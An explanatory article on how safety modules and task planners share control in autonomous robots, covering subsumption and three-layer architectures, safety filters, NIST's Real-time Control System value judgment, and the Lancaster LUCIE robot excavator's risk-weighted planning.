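# How safety modules and task planners share control of autonomous systems

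## How control is divided between task and safety

An autonomous robot, aircraft or car must complete its task while avoiding harm, and the safest action is often not the quickest. Since the 1980s, engineers have dealt with this conflict by splitting the control system into a task planner, which chooses actions that lead to the assigned goal, and a safety module, which judges or limits those actions. The safety module may be anything from a few lines of braking logic to a second computer. Designs differ in how much power the safety module has, what information the two parts exchange, and whether the planner can respond when the safety module flags an action as unsafe.

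A wheeled robot carrying tools across a building site might have two routes to the store: a straight 40-metre route that passes half a metre from the edge of an open trench, and a 65-metre route around the end of the trench. Ground robots are known to have trouble with drops like this. In the field trials for *Air-Ground Collaboration with SPOMP* (2024), curbs were the most common reason for human safety drivers to take the controls, especially where a robot approached from above and could hardly distinguish the edge from a mild downslope.

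To make the crossing, the robot needs sensors such as cameras, sonar or laser scanners. It uses their readings to build a world model, a stored estimate of its surroundings that lets it predict the results of its actions. The planner uses this model and the goal to plan a route, and a low-level controller turns the route into wheel speeds many times a second.

### Two ways of layering a robot

Until about 1985, most researchers joined these parts in a single chain, which Gat calls sense-plan-act in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998). Information runs one way, from sensors to world model to plan to wheels. Planning is slow, so a digger may park on the route while the planner is still computing. If one step fails, the robot carries out the remaining steps in the wrong place. Gat called this problem "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase their robots to press the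 emergency stop.

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1985), written at MIT, divided the controller by behaviour instead of by processing stage. Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture, and a journal published it in 1986. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it explore. The levels continue up to level 7, where the robot would reason about how objects behave and change its plans accordingly. The layers run in parallel, and Brooks's rule was to build level 0 first, debug it thoroughly and never alter it again.

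Level 0 works on sonar echoes. If something is directly ahead, a module called collide sends the motors a halt signal. Another module treats every echo as a repulsive force that falls off with the fifth power of distance, and when the sum of these forces grows large, the robot moves away. Higher layers interfere with lower ones through two kinds of wire. A signal on a suppressing wire replaces a module's normal input for a set time, and a signal on an inhibiting wire blocks a module's output. When level 1 has a heading to follow, its command replaces level 0's command to move away, although level 1 also bends the heading away from obstacles. If the upper layer produces nothing in time, the lower one carries on.

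The top level, however, has final control. To begin a planned motion, level 2 halts the robot and blocks several signal paths in the lower levels, so for about two seconds the robot cannot dodge an approaching object. Level 2 also inhibits the collision reflex while the robot turns on the spot, because a robot that is only turning cannot drive forward into anything. At that point, Brooks had tested all this only in simulation, where the wandering robot hit no obstacles. Level 0 would probably have failed to avoid the trench anyway, because a hole returns no echo and so exerts no repulsive force.

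Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who experimented with subsumption, objected in 1991 that "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels", in a passage that Gat quotes. By then, at least three groups had independently developed a three-layer architecture. Its controller is a set of fast feedback loops with almost no memory. Above it, a sequencer tracks what has happened so far and selects the behaviour the controller should run. A deliberator does the slow work, especially planning, and the robot may switch behaviour several times before the deliberator returns a result.

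In Gat's robot Alfred, which used this scheme, the controller handled safety with one routine that ran all the time. The routine backed the robot up after a bump, stopped it if an obstacle was in a close zone, slowed it down if one was in a wider zone, and otherwise sped it up gradually. When a wall-following robot's sonar beam glances off a wall, the reading falsely indicates open space, and the robot steers into the wall unless such a routine stops it. When an obstacle was directly ahead, Alfred's controller had no basis for choosing which way to turn, so the sequencer chose. Alfred was the only robot to finish the coffee-delivery event at a 1993 contest, which is evidence for the whole design more than for the safety routine.

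Nav2, a widely used open-source navigation package, still uses this pattern. Its *Collision Monitor* sits below the planner and reads the sensors directly instead of using the planner's map. It slows or stops the robot when obstacle points appear in a zone around it, and otherwise passes the velocity command through unchanged. If several zones trigger at once, it applies the most restrictive action. With a laser scanner, each check takes about 5 milliseconds.

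### What separation buys and what it costs

The main argument for a separate safety module is that engineers can test a small part more fully than a large one. If the whole robot makes 50 crossings without a fall, this shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that its failure rate is below 5.8 per cent, by the arithmetic in *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot models and learning. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 crossings without a fall, and a new version of the planner restarts the count. By contrast, a rule that stops the wheels at a set distance from a mapped edge is short enough for an engineer to check case by case, and it need not change when the planner does. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice in industry, where standards such as IEC 61508 have engineers analyse hazards and then assign required integrity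 levels to the particular functions that guard against them.

Separating the checker from the planner does not guarantee safety. According to *Physical AI*, the checker also needs valid constraints, enough speed to meet its deadlines, and causes of failure that differ sufficiently from the planner's. If both use the same map and the trench is missing from it, both will make the same mistake.

The drawback is that a safety module usually has no information about the goal. If a robot arm has to pick up a cup, for example, a collision filter treats the cup as an obstacle. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, addressed this in arms that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a verbal instruction directly into movements. They read the target from the planner itself, where a single attention head, a component that weights parts of the image,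 reliably marked the object the arm was heading for. The filter then exempted that object.

An override can also put the robot in states where its planner performs badly. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) examined how a filter's corrections push learned policies into states that the training demonstrations did not cover, so that the arm avoids the collision but then fails at the task. They kept the filter and trained the policies on demonstrations that reached the same goal by varied paths. Without using more demonstrations in total, they raised the share of safe and successful trials from 0 with ordinary training to as much as 90 per cent.

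Another approach is to prevent the safety module from leaving the planned path. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) only slows the robot down, and in simulation it achieved 51 per cent higher task success than a filter that steers. Slowing down works when a person is briefly in the way, but not when there is a trench across the route. Huang and colleagues raise the same objection for any situation where the robot has to take a detour.

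### Four arrangements at the trench

A planner can include safety as a term in its own score. This requires a number for risk, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose the robot falls in on one in 200 straight crossings, and a fall does 20,000 euros of damage. The risk is then 0.005 × 20,000 = 100 euros per crossing. If the detour reduces the probability to one in 20,000, its risk is 1 euro. If travel costs half a euro per metre, the straight route scores 20 + 100 = 120 and the detour scores 32.50 + 1 = 33.50, so the planner takes the detour. But if someone enters the damage as 2,000 euros, the totals become 30 and 32.60, and the robot takes the straight route along the edge.

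James Albus's architecture at the US standards institute NIST put this kind of calculation in a separate module called value judgment. This allows a single decision to account for both safety and progress, but a large enough gain can outweigh any risk. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes safety terms in a learning system's reward as soft constraints, which make unsafe actions less likely but do not guarantee safety. If the reward is badly specified, the system can even learn unsafe behaviour from it.

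With a veto, the safety module rejects the planner's straight route, and the robot stays where it is until the planner proposes something else. If the module gives no reason, the planner may propose a route only 10 centimetres further from the edge and have that rejected too. Krasowski and colleagues write the check as a function that returns 1 for an action it has verified as safe and 0 for everything else. As long as the underlying model covers the real system, the function never passes an unsafe action, but it may reject a safe one, such as driving over firm ground that it cannot verify as firm. In a variant called action masking, the module applies the veto in advance, so the planner can choose only among verified actions.

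In a takeover, the safety module has its own controller. The planner drives until the robot nears the limit, then the safety module brakes or backs away, and may return control later. This pattern is called run-time assurance, and NASA has built it into an aircraft architecture in which an unproven controller acts while a simpler, trusted one monitors it. The switch must happen early enough for the robot to stop. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot travels 0.6 metres before the brakes act and another metre before it stops, so a switch 1.5 metres from the edge is too late. Stopping can also be unsafe. *Physical AI* gives the example of a legged robot that freezes in mid-stride and falls over.

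The gentlest intervention is to correct the command, which is the work of a safety filter. At each step the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that still satisfies a safety condition:

minimise ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

Here u is the command sent to the wheels, and u_plan is the planner's command. The control barrier function h measures how far the robot is inside the safe region, and α sets how fast the robot may use up that margin. If the safe region begins 1 metre from the trench, a robot 1.5 metres from the edge has h = 0.5. With α = 1 per second, it may approach the trench at no more than 0.5 metres per second. If the planner commands 2 metres per second along the trench and 0.8 towards it, the filter leaves the 2 unchanged and reduces the 0.8 to 0.5. The permitted approach speed falls as the margin shrinks and reaches zero at h = 0.

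Each correction from a filter of this kind is based only on the present step, so small corrections can add up. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of how much correction will be needed later. At the trench, this could mean one early turn instead of a long series of nudges. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, the average intervention effort fell by about half.

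Krasowski and colleagues compared the stronger arrangements on two standard control problems, an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. They tested three methods: masking unsafe actions, replacing them, and correcting them to the nearest safe action. All three kept the system safe. Replacement, the crudest, gave the best average performance across five learning algorithms, and performance improved further when the learner was also penalized each time the safety check intervened. Two small problems are not enough to show which method would work best on a building site, but the penalty result suggests that an override works better when the planner receives some signal that it happened. Combinations of methods are common. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) recommends rejecting whole plans only when necessary and otherwise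 changing commands as little as possible.

### Risk, confidence and negotiation

Confidence and risk are different quantities, but designers often use a confidence level as a measure of risk. Confidence is a module's estimate of how likely its perception, prediction or plan is to be correct. For example, a robot's camera software might assign 60 per cent confidence to "trench" and 40 per cent to "shadow". Those figures don't measure how deep the trench is or how close the wheels will pass. Risk can be negligible even when confidence is low, as when the robot cannot tell a shadow from a stain on the concrete. It can also be grave when the robot has identified the trench with high confidence but is about to drive along the edge.

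Park and colleagues' filter measures its confidence by comparing the attention on the most likely target with the attention on the runner-up. If the gap is too small, it treats everything in the scene as an obstacle, including the likely target. This is a cautious response to uncertainty, but it doesn't involve any estimate of harm. Even the term "risk" does not always refer to harm in the literature. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a method that defines "risk" as the probability that the robot fails at its task, whether or not the failure hurts anything.

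Negotiation needs an equally strict definition. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981), which addresses how networked computers can share work, sets three conditions: information flows both ways, each party evaluates it from its own perspective, and they reach agreement by mutual selection. Either party may also decline every available option and wait. Applied to safety, negotiation means that the safety module's assessment changes the plan and the planner's situation changes what the safety module requires.

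At the trench, the planner could propose passing half a metre from the edge at 1.5 metres per second. The safety module would require a full metre at that speed. If the planner then reported that a stack of pipes leaves only 0.7 metres, the module could accept that distance at a crawl, since a slow robot stops in a few centimetres. The planner would then compare the crawl with the detour. In this exchange, each module adjusts to the other. When a veto is followed by a new plan, only the planner adjusts. Park and colleagues' filter adjusts its requirements to the planner's target, but it sends the planner no judgement to plan with.

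It is not obvious that a safety module should negotiate at all. Davis and Smith assumed parties "perfectly willing to accommodate one another", and set aside the harder case of parties whose aims conflict. If a planner's report can relax a safety limit, a false report can relax it too. Negotiation over safety therefore needs either a minimum level of safety that no message can reduce, or a way for the safety module to verify what the planner reports.

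### Four questions for any design

The names that designers choose are a poor guide to how their systems work. Four questions do better:

1. Who has the last word? When the parts disagree, some arbitration rule decides whose command reaches the motors.
2. What do the parts send each other: a yes or no, a risk figure, a confidence level, a score of consequences, a changed command?
3. Can the planner answer, and does its answer alter what the safety module demands?
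4. What did the tests measure?

Safety and task completion need to be considered together, because a robot can score well on safety by never moving, and a filter that prevents collisions can appear to make performance worse if only completion is counted. Park and colleagues report the two measures both separately and combined. In one suite of simulated tasks with moving obstacles, adding a safety filter reduced the share of episodes that a robot arm completed from 86.5 to 66.5 per cent. It also cut the share of episodes with a collision from 84.5 to 29 per cent, and raised the share completed without a collision from 14.5 to 54.5 per cent.

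## Value judgment in the NIST Real-time Control System

The Real-time Control System (RCS) is a scheme for organising the software of an intelligent machine. Anthony Barbera first built it in the mid-1970s to control a laboratory robot at the US agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). James Albus, who later headed the agency's Intelligent Systems Division, expanded it into a general architecture for factories, vehicles and, in theory, animals. He added the value judgment module, which weighs cost against danger.

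Albus (1991), in *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence*, argued that an intelligent system acts to raise its chances of success, where success means reaching goals that come from outside the system. An animal's goals come from natural selection, and a machine's come from its designers, programmers and operators. To choose between actions, the system needs a way to rank their results. Animals rank them using emotions, which Albus traced to the brain's limbic system. He thought that a machine with no equivalent would have no basis even for turning right instead of left.

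### Four functions in every node

The software of an RCS machine forms a tree of control nodes. Each node takes commands from one node above it, issues commands to the nodes below it, and contains the same four functions.

Sensory processing compares sensor readings with those the node expected. Close matches let the node recognise objects and events, and mismatches reveal errors in its world model. The world model combines a database of maps and objects with a simulator, so other functions can query it about the present ("What is?") or about the result of a possible action ("What if?"). Value judgment rates both the current situation and the simulated results of plans. Behaviour generation, the task planner, breaks the node's command into subtasks, chooses among possible plans and supervises their execution.

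Everything passes through the world model, which is the main difference from Brooks's layers, in which behaviour responds directly to the sensors. *4D/RCS* (Albus, Huang and colleagues, 2002), which describes the version for military vehicles, argues that a model allows more sophisticated behaviour because it combines readings from many sensors over time with knowledge from before the mission. On the building site, a site plan loaded in advance would put the trench in the world model even if the robot's sonar missed it.

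### One planning cycle

A planning cycle begins with a command in a fixed form that specifies an action, the object to act on, and the goal state. Suppose the robot on the building site receives a command to take its tools to the store. In the sequence Albus describes in *The NIST Real-Time Control System (RCS)*, a job assigner first divides the work among the robot's subsystems, such as driving and camera pointing, and allocates resources to them. A scheduler for each subsystem then draws up a series of subtasks and coordinates it with the other schedules. The result is a tentative plan, perhaps the 40-metre route past the trench.

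Behaviour generation sends this plan to the world model, whose simulator predicts that the robot will arrive after 40 metres and that its wheels will pass half a metre from the edge on the way. Value judgment analyses the cost, benefit, risk and payoff of this predicted outcome and returns an evaluation to a plan selector inside behaviour generation. The plan selector either requests another tentative plan, such as the 65-metre detour, or sends the best plan so far to the executors. The executors then continually compare the robot's estimated position with the planned path and issue commands to reduce the difference.

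A planner can also run this loop as a systematic search. It predicts the state each possible action leads to, value judgment evaluates each state, and the path to the best one becomes the plan. The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 paths. Albus therefore suggested that no planner should have to look more than about ten steps ahead. Other planners, instead of searching, pick a ready-made plan by a rule such as "in case x, use plan y".

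If a subtask fails during execution, the machine may not have time for another round of proposals and scores. Within one control cycle, the executor then switches to an emergency subtask from the existing plan while the planner looks for a replacement.

### What value judgment computes

Value judgment is only partly a safety module, because its outputs cover more than risk. Albus and colleagues list these outputs as the cost, risk and benefit of actions and plans; the importance of objects, events and situations; the reliability of information; and the reward or punishment that an event represents, which the system can use for learning.

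Value judgment produces numbers that Albus calls value state-variables. They can be attached to a plan, an object, a person or a region of a map, and many pair two opposites on a scale from −10 to +10. In one of his examples, a visitor to a farm sees a cow named Bertha. The visitor's mental record of Bertha includes her position, her weight of 1,050 pounds, an attraction value of 3 and a confidence–fear value of −2, which means the visitor is slightly afraid of cows.

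The variables that bear most directly on risk are these:

| Variable | What it measures | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | A bad or dangerous situation, observed or predicted | Avoidance or flight |
| Comfort | Absence of stress, pain or fear, or relief from them | Under stress, a search for safe places |
| Hope | Predicted success | More effort on the task |
| Frustration | Failure to reach a goal, given its priority and the time spent on it | Possibly a switch to another task |
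| Despair | A bad situation that no available plan avoids | Withdrawal |
| Confidence | Estimated probability that something is correct | Bolder behaviour |
| Uncertainty | Lack of confidence | Closer attention to an uncertain object, or general caution if the machine doubts itself |
| Priority | Importance of a task | Order of tasks, effort, and how much risk and cost is acceptable |

The list also includes drives, which measure internal needs. In a machine, these might be remaining fuel, boiler pressure or battery charge.

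Albus writes value judgment as a function:

E = V(S)

Here S is a list of conditions in the world model, including the state of the machine itself, and E is the resulting list of values. For each value he suggests a weighted sum:

e_j(t + dt) = Σ_i (k · d/dt + 1) s_i(t) · w_ij

In this formula, s_i is one of the conditions, w_ij is its weight in value j, and k sets how much its rate of change counts. Suppose s measures closeness to the trench on a scale from 0 to 10, k is 1 second, and the weight is −1. A robot standing still at a closeness of 4 gets a value of −4. If it is at the same spot but driving towards the trench, so that s rises by 3 per second, it gets −(4 + 3) = −7. If it is backing away fast enough for s to fall by 5 per second, it gets +1, even though it is still at a closeness of 4. Albus intended this, because he wanted escape from pain to be briefly rewarding, and more rewarding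 the faster the escape.

He also gives a formula for an overall value, happiness:

happiness = (k · d/dt + 1)(success − expectation + hope − frustration + love − hate + comfort − fear + joy − despair)

Every weight here is +1 or −1 for the sake of illustration, and Albus notes that different brains may weight the same variables differently.

Confidence and risk are separate variables in this scheme, but they can jointly affect behaviour. The machine pursues its goal cautiously when a task has high hope but low confidence, and more aggressively when both are high. Albus describes this combination only in words.

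Confidence has a more exact role in updating the world model. When a sensor reading disagrees with the model, the model moves only part of the way towards the reading. In the formula that Albus gives for learning an object's attributes, that fraction, the gain, is

gain = K_s × (1 − K_m) × V

where K_s is the confidence in the sensor reading, K_m is the confidence in the model's prediction, and V is the importance of the attribute. Suppose that the robot's map shows level ground, but the camera measures a hole 1.5 metres deep. If K_s is 0.9, K_m is 0.8 and V is 1, the gain is 0.18, and the first update lowers the ground in the map by only 27 centimetres. Further mismatches reduce K_m, so later corrections are larger. The low gain protects the map from noisy readings, but it also means that a confident map is slow to show a new trench.

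Values can also cover a whole map as an overlay, so that a planner can steer away from regions marked with danger as it would avoid steep ground on an elevation map. Albus and colleagues add that the machine can derive steering commands from the gradient of cost and risk, the direction in which they change fastest. Where the planner uses a network of routes instead of a grid, a single link can have several costs, which can depend on the direction of travel, as on a hill or a one-way street.

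### The same danger at several scales

Each level in the tree works about ten times more slowly than the one below it and plans about ten times further ahead. Albus took the first half of this rule from control theory, where nested feedback loops tend to become unstable unless their speeds differ by about that much. The second half keeps planning manageable, since a planner limited to ten steps can look a day ahead only if its steps are long. His 1991 example has seven levels, with time intervals from 3 milliseconds to one day. He called the tenfold rule a theorem, but he used that word for statements he believed could be proved, and he left most of them unproven.

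The version for military vehicles gives a definite schedule. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the four levels within a single vehicle would divide the problem of the trench roughly as follows:

| Level | Plans ahead | Replans every | Distance covered by the plan | Decision at the trench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 1 minute | 5 seconds | 90 metres | Straight route or detour |
| Subsystem | 5 seconds | 500 milliseconds | 7.5 metres | Clearance from the edge |
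| Primitive | 500 milliseconds | 50 milliseconds | 75 centimetres | Smooth steering and braking |
| Servo | 50 milliseconds | 5 milliseconds | 7.5 centimetres | Signals to each actuator |

Albus and colleagues add nodes above the vehicle for a section, a platoon, a company and a battalion. The battalion's plans cover 24 hours. The steps between these upper levels are smaller, with factors of about five to ten.

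Every node has its own value judgment, so each level can assess the trench at its own scale, but the architecture does not ensure that it will. In an example by Albus and colleagues, value judgment minimises jerk or acceleration at levels one and two, energy or time at levels three and four, and risk or exposure to enemy action at levels five and six. The single vehicle is level four, below the levels that minimise risk. A vehicle built exactly on this pattern would avoid obstacles at the subsystem level, but none of its own levels would choose a plan because it was low-risk.

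A lower node also has to work within the choice made above it. Once the vehicle level has picked the straight route, the driving subsystem can keep the wheels as far from the edge as that route allows. If it finds no acceptable path, it cannot choose the detour itself, but it can report failure to the vehicle level, which can then try something else.

### What NIST built

For most of its history, RCS had no value judgment module. *A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994) describes four generations. RCS-1 combined each command with sensor feedback to compute a response, and it controlled a robot arm that followed objects by sight. RCS-2, developed for automated manufacturing in the early 1980s, added a separate set of algorithms for sensory processing. Its designers defined eight levels and built six. RCS-3, used in projects for undersea vehicles and a space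 station robot, added a world model that allowed the system to plan. RCS-4 was the first to represent value judgment explicitly, and NIST was still developing it in 1994, three years after Albus published the theory.

In RCS-3 applications, the planning software often contained the values implicitly, or a human operator supplied them. Albus expected this to be enough for factories and construction, where the surroundings are orderly and an operator can stay in contact. His example of a robot in a machining workstation includes cost and benefit functions at levels three to five, where the robot plans paths and whole tasks, but not at the two levels below. He intended RCS-4 for battlefields, the deep sea and distant planets, where a machine would have to make value judgments on its own.

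Engineers built systems on RCS "to varying degrees" for machine-tool loading, machining, the deburring and chamfering of metal parts, space station robots, undersea and land vehicles, coal mining, mail handling and submarine automation. Human operators did the work of some subsystems, such as the fixturing subsystem, which holds the parts in place in the deburring workstation. The range of applications is good evidence that engineers found the architecture useful for organising software, but it provides little evidence about value judgment. Neither the 1991 paper nor the 1994 report includes a test of a machine with the module against one without it. Albus and Meystel (1997), in *Behavior Generation in Intelligent Systems*, called the successes "only particular solutions".

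The US Army's Demo III programme for unmanned ground vehicles came closer to the conditions that RCS-4 was meant for. In *4-D/RCS*, Albus (1997) combined RCS with a German machine vision method that tracks objects through space and time. The vehicles were to drive cross-country at 33 kilometres per hour by day and detect raised obstacles and holes early enough to slow down. Albus acknowledged that only a few laboratory systems had world models that could update themselves fast enough, and that ravines and craters were among the hardest obstacles to detect. Scanning laser sensors produced one to four images per second. At one image per second, a vehicle moving at full cross-country speed would travel more than 9 metres between images.

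Two early versions of 4D/RCS supported the design and testing of the Demo III vehicles. The 2002 version extended the architecture to formations of manned and unmanned vehicles, but its guidance on value judgment still reads like a specification, listing what the module may compute at each level. Albus and Barbera (2004), in *RCS*, presented the architecture as a design for any level of intelligence, up to human performance, though this was a stated purpose and not a test result.

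Some critics found RCS too rigid because it forces every system into the same structure. Albus replied that they had misunderstood the purpose of a reference model, which defines functions and the connections between them but leaves the implementation open. This is a fair answer, but it also means that knowing a robot uses RCS is not enough to know how, or even whether, it calculates risk.

### Advice without a veto

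Value judgment has no direct control over the motors. It returns a score, and behaviour generation decides what to do with it. In the description of the cycle, the plan selector can only replan or send the best plan so far. If trenches blocked every route to the store, it could keep replanning, but the best plan could still be very dangerous.

A weighted sum makes this more likely. In the happiness formula, a success of 9 and a fear of 6, with all other terms at zero and nothing changing, give +3. Doubling the weight on fear would change the result to −3, but a larger success could make it positive again. Albus and colleagues write that value judgment processes "set limits on risk", which suggests a firmer constraint, but they give no formula for these limits and no rule for when every plan exceeds them.

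The mechanisms for stopping the machine are outside value judgment. Each task has a task frame, a data structure that stores the knowledge needed to carry it out. In the 1994 version, the frame includes disabling conditions that interrupt or abort the task, with an emergency procedure for each. An engineer could enter "less than one metre from a mapped edge" as a disabling condition, and the executor would act on it without input from value judgment. Human operators can also override the system, pause it or trigger an emergency stop. The architecture therefore allows hard safety limits. The builders of a robot excavator at Lancaster, who later extended the architecture with probabilities, nevertheless claimed that it ignores safety.

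The exchange between planner and value judgment also does not amount to negotiation. The planner can propose a different plan after a poor score, but it cannot change how plans are scored, because the same predicted result under the same conditions always gets the same score. A human commander can change the scoring by setting priorities. In Albus's example, prioritizing safety may produce conservative tactics, while prioritizing aggression may produce an attack. Albus does use the word "negotiations" in 1991, but he applies it to planners that must reconcile conflicting constraints with one another.

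A more fundamental weakness is that value judgment depends on the same world model as the planner whose proposals it scores. If the world model represents the edge of the trench as firm ground when it is about to crumble, the planner will propose the straight route and value judgment will rate it as safe. Value judgment estimates the model's reliability by comparing the model's predictions with sensor readings, but this helps only when the sensors can detect the problem.

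Albus recognised that perception could reinforce this kind of error. Once his system has identified an object, it raises the threshold for any competing interpretation. This keeps it from losing track of the object when the data are noisy, but also biases its perception towards what it predicts. In 2002, Albus and colleagues accepted that a system can never establish for certain that the objects in its model exist. It can only estimate the probability from how well the model predicts events, and act once that probability passes a threshold. They judged the model by whether it led to successful behaviour. That is a reasonable test for things the robot meets all the time, but a poor one for rare dangers. For example, a map that omits the trench makes accurate predictions until the robot reaches the edge.

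The architecture also does not specify where the values come from. A programmer or operator can enter them directly, or value judgment can compute them, but somebody has to choose the weights. Some later designers wrote explicit ethical rules for this purpose. Albus suggested that a system could learn its values from reward and punishment. Reward makes the machine more likely to repeat a task, which brings more reward. He warned that this loop can saturate and produce "effects like addiction" unless something like fatigue or boredom counteracts it. Punishment attaches an expectation of harm, or fear, to the steps that led to the bad result, so that the planner avoids them next time.

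Learning this way is slow and expensive when accidents are rare and serious. If the robot falls into the trench on one in 200 straight crossings, it will complete an average of 199 before its first fall. Each of those crossings rewards the straight route, and the first punishment comes with a fall that costs 20,000 euros.

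## The Lancaster robot excavator: weighing risk against progress

LUCIE, the Lancaster University Computerised Intelligent Excavator, is a robot digger that a British university team built from a small commercial machine, the JCB 801. The project began around 1991 and aimed to dig accurate trenches in varied soil without a driver. When the team extended the automation from the digging arm to the tracks, they had to decide which part of the software should be responsible for safety. In 1996 they proposed a separate safety manager that could block any dangerous action. By 2007 they had moved safety into value judgment, the module that scores plans in Albus's architecture, so that danger was expressed as a number and weighed against progress.

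An excavator is hard to make safe. Seward and Garman wrote in April 1996 that its power-to-weight ratio is about ten times that of a conventional industrial robot, and that its arm can push hard enough to overturn the machine. A factory can put a fixed fence around a robot arm, but this doesn't work for an excavator because it moves as it digs.

### A manager that could refuse

In an early study of the hazards, *Safety critical systems for robot excavation*, Zhang, Bradley and Seward (1993) divided the space around the machine into six zones, from the small volume around the arm, through the emergency stopping distance, to the edge of the working area. The danger from an object depended on its zone and what the machine was doing. A pile of bricks just beyond the arm's reach is no direct hazard to an excavator digging in one place, but if the excavator is driving towards the bricks, even an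 emergency stop comes too late. A simple ban on contact would not have worked, because the bucket has to hit the ground to dig.

The Lancaster team could not realistically prove that the digging software was safe. The software needed about 70 if-then rules, users might want to train it for new tasks, and it had to work on unpredictable sites, according to *LUCIE the Robot Excavator* (Seward, Margrave and colleagues, 1996). The team therefore proposed a safety manager with its own processor. The manager would monitor the surroundings, give permission for any behaviour that could be dangerous, and block actions that might create a hazard, but it would not help decide how to dig. Seward and Garman, who described it as still under development, compared it to a conscience and to the protection system of a nuclear plant, which does not run the plant but can intervene to prevent an accident.

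A veto like this depends on what the safety manager can detect. The main obstacle sensor was a laser scanner on top of the cab, which swept an almost perfectly horizontal plane. Seward and colleagues warned that it could miss objects below the beam, and that the boom could create blind spots by crossing its field of view. An open trench also lies below the beam, so the safety manager would have needed a map or another sensor to keep the excavator from driving into it.

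The 1996 paper gives examples of standards such a machine might have to meet. It must cause no more accidents than a similar excavator with a human driver, and it must be available for at least 75 per cent of a 24-hour working day. These standards can conflict, because a safety manager that kept stopping the machine would prevent accidents but also prevent it from finishing its trenches.

*Safety analysis of autonomous excavator functionality* (Seward, Pace and colleagues, 2000) still made the safety manager responsible for all aspects of operational safety, and used a hazard analysis to develop the manager's specification. *An Approach to Safety for a Robotic Excavator* (Pace and Seward, 2000), however, described how to build safety into the control framework so that several levels of control could deal with it.

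In *Safe and effective navigation of autonomous robots in hazardous environments* (2007), Seward, Pace and Agate took this second approach much further. Their excavator had two onboard computers, one for tactical decisions and one for moving the arm and tracks, and neither ran a separate safety manager. They argued that heavy restrictions on a site robot and its surroundings would make it less useful, so its safety had to depend mostly on how it chose its actions. A planner that accounts for safety can route the robot well clear of a trench from the start, rather than relying on a veto to stop it at the edge.

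### Does Albus's architecture ignore safety?

Seward and colleagues adopted Albus's Real-time Control System (RCS) after corresponding with him, and set out to add probabilities to it, partly because, they claimed, RCS "does not take into consideration safety in general". That claim is wrong about the architecture's aims. In the same paper, they repeat Albus's definition of value judgment, whose first item is computing the "cost, risk, and benefit of actions and plans". Albus's list of values also includes fear.

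Later in the paper, Seward and colleagues make the narrower claim that RCS does not "explicitly" consider safety. This is easier to defend, because Albus named risk as an output but did not specify which accidents to count, how to find their probabilities or how to rate their severity. Albus and colleagues mention safety in their summary of the 2002 version, but this does not settle the matter, because they list it with mapping, communication and graphics as an area in which the architecture could help engineers develop standards.

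Seward and colleagues also claimed that RCS "does not deal with uncertainty", which is too strong for a similar reason. Albus's machines keep track of how reliable their information is, but he left out a procedure for including that uncertainty in a plan's score. If a robot's map could misplace a trench by half a metre in either direction, a route past the trench has several possible outcomes, and the planner needs a rule for combining them into one number.

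### Choosing actions under uncertainty

For this rule, Seward and colleagues turned to the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for choosing actions when both the present situation and the results of an action are uncertain. It has six parts:

- S, the set of possible states of the world. For the excavator, a state covers both the machine, including its position, tilt and faults, and the site, including obstacles and the condition of the ground.
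- A, the set of available actions, such as a speed for each track.
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R, the reward, which measures how good or bad a result is.
- Ω, the set of possible observations.
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o after action a has led to state s′.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there. "Partially observable" means that the robot cannot read the state directly from its sensors. It keeps a belief instead, which is a probability for every possible state. In the standard form of the model, the robot updates its belief b after each action and observation:

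b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum gives how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation, and the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a robot has driven forward, and the prediction gives a 30 per cent chance that a trench is now less than a metre ahead. The robot's sensor detects a trench at this distance 90 per cent of the time, and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no trench. If the sensor signals a trench, the probability rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. If it signals clear ground, the probability falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63) = 0.05. The robot still takes this 5 per cent chance into account when it evaluates its next move, whereas a map that marked the ground as clear would leave it out.

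This process fits the four functions of an RCS node. Sensory processing estimates the current state and its probability. The world model stores the belief and predicts where each action could lead, value judgment assigns the rewards, and behaviour generation selects the action with the highest total. Seward and colleagues calculated the probabilities using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables influence one another.

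### A fault tree inside the controller

The controller also has to work out whether a predicted state would cause an accident, and Seward and colleagues used fault trees for this. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through its possible causes, joining them with "and" where an event needs all of them and "or" where any one is enough. Engineers normally draw fault trees at the design stage, as the Lancaster team did in 1996, but the 2007 controller used them while the robot was running to assess every candidate action.

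The team's hazard analysis covered three kinds of accident: hitting an object on the surface, hitting an underground object while digging, and toppling over. Most of the basic causes in the excavator's fault trees were features of the site that the robot might misjudge, such as poor traction or the width of a gap between obstacles, whereas most in a conventional fault tree are broken components.

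The tree for toppling has two main branches. The excavator can topple in normal driving if the ground tilts beyond a certain limit. It can also topple on less tilted ground if something makes it rock, such as a sudden rotation or driving fast over rugged ground.

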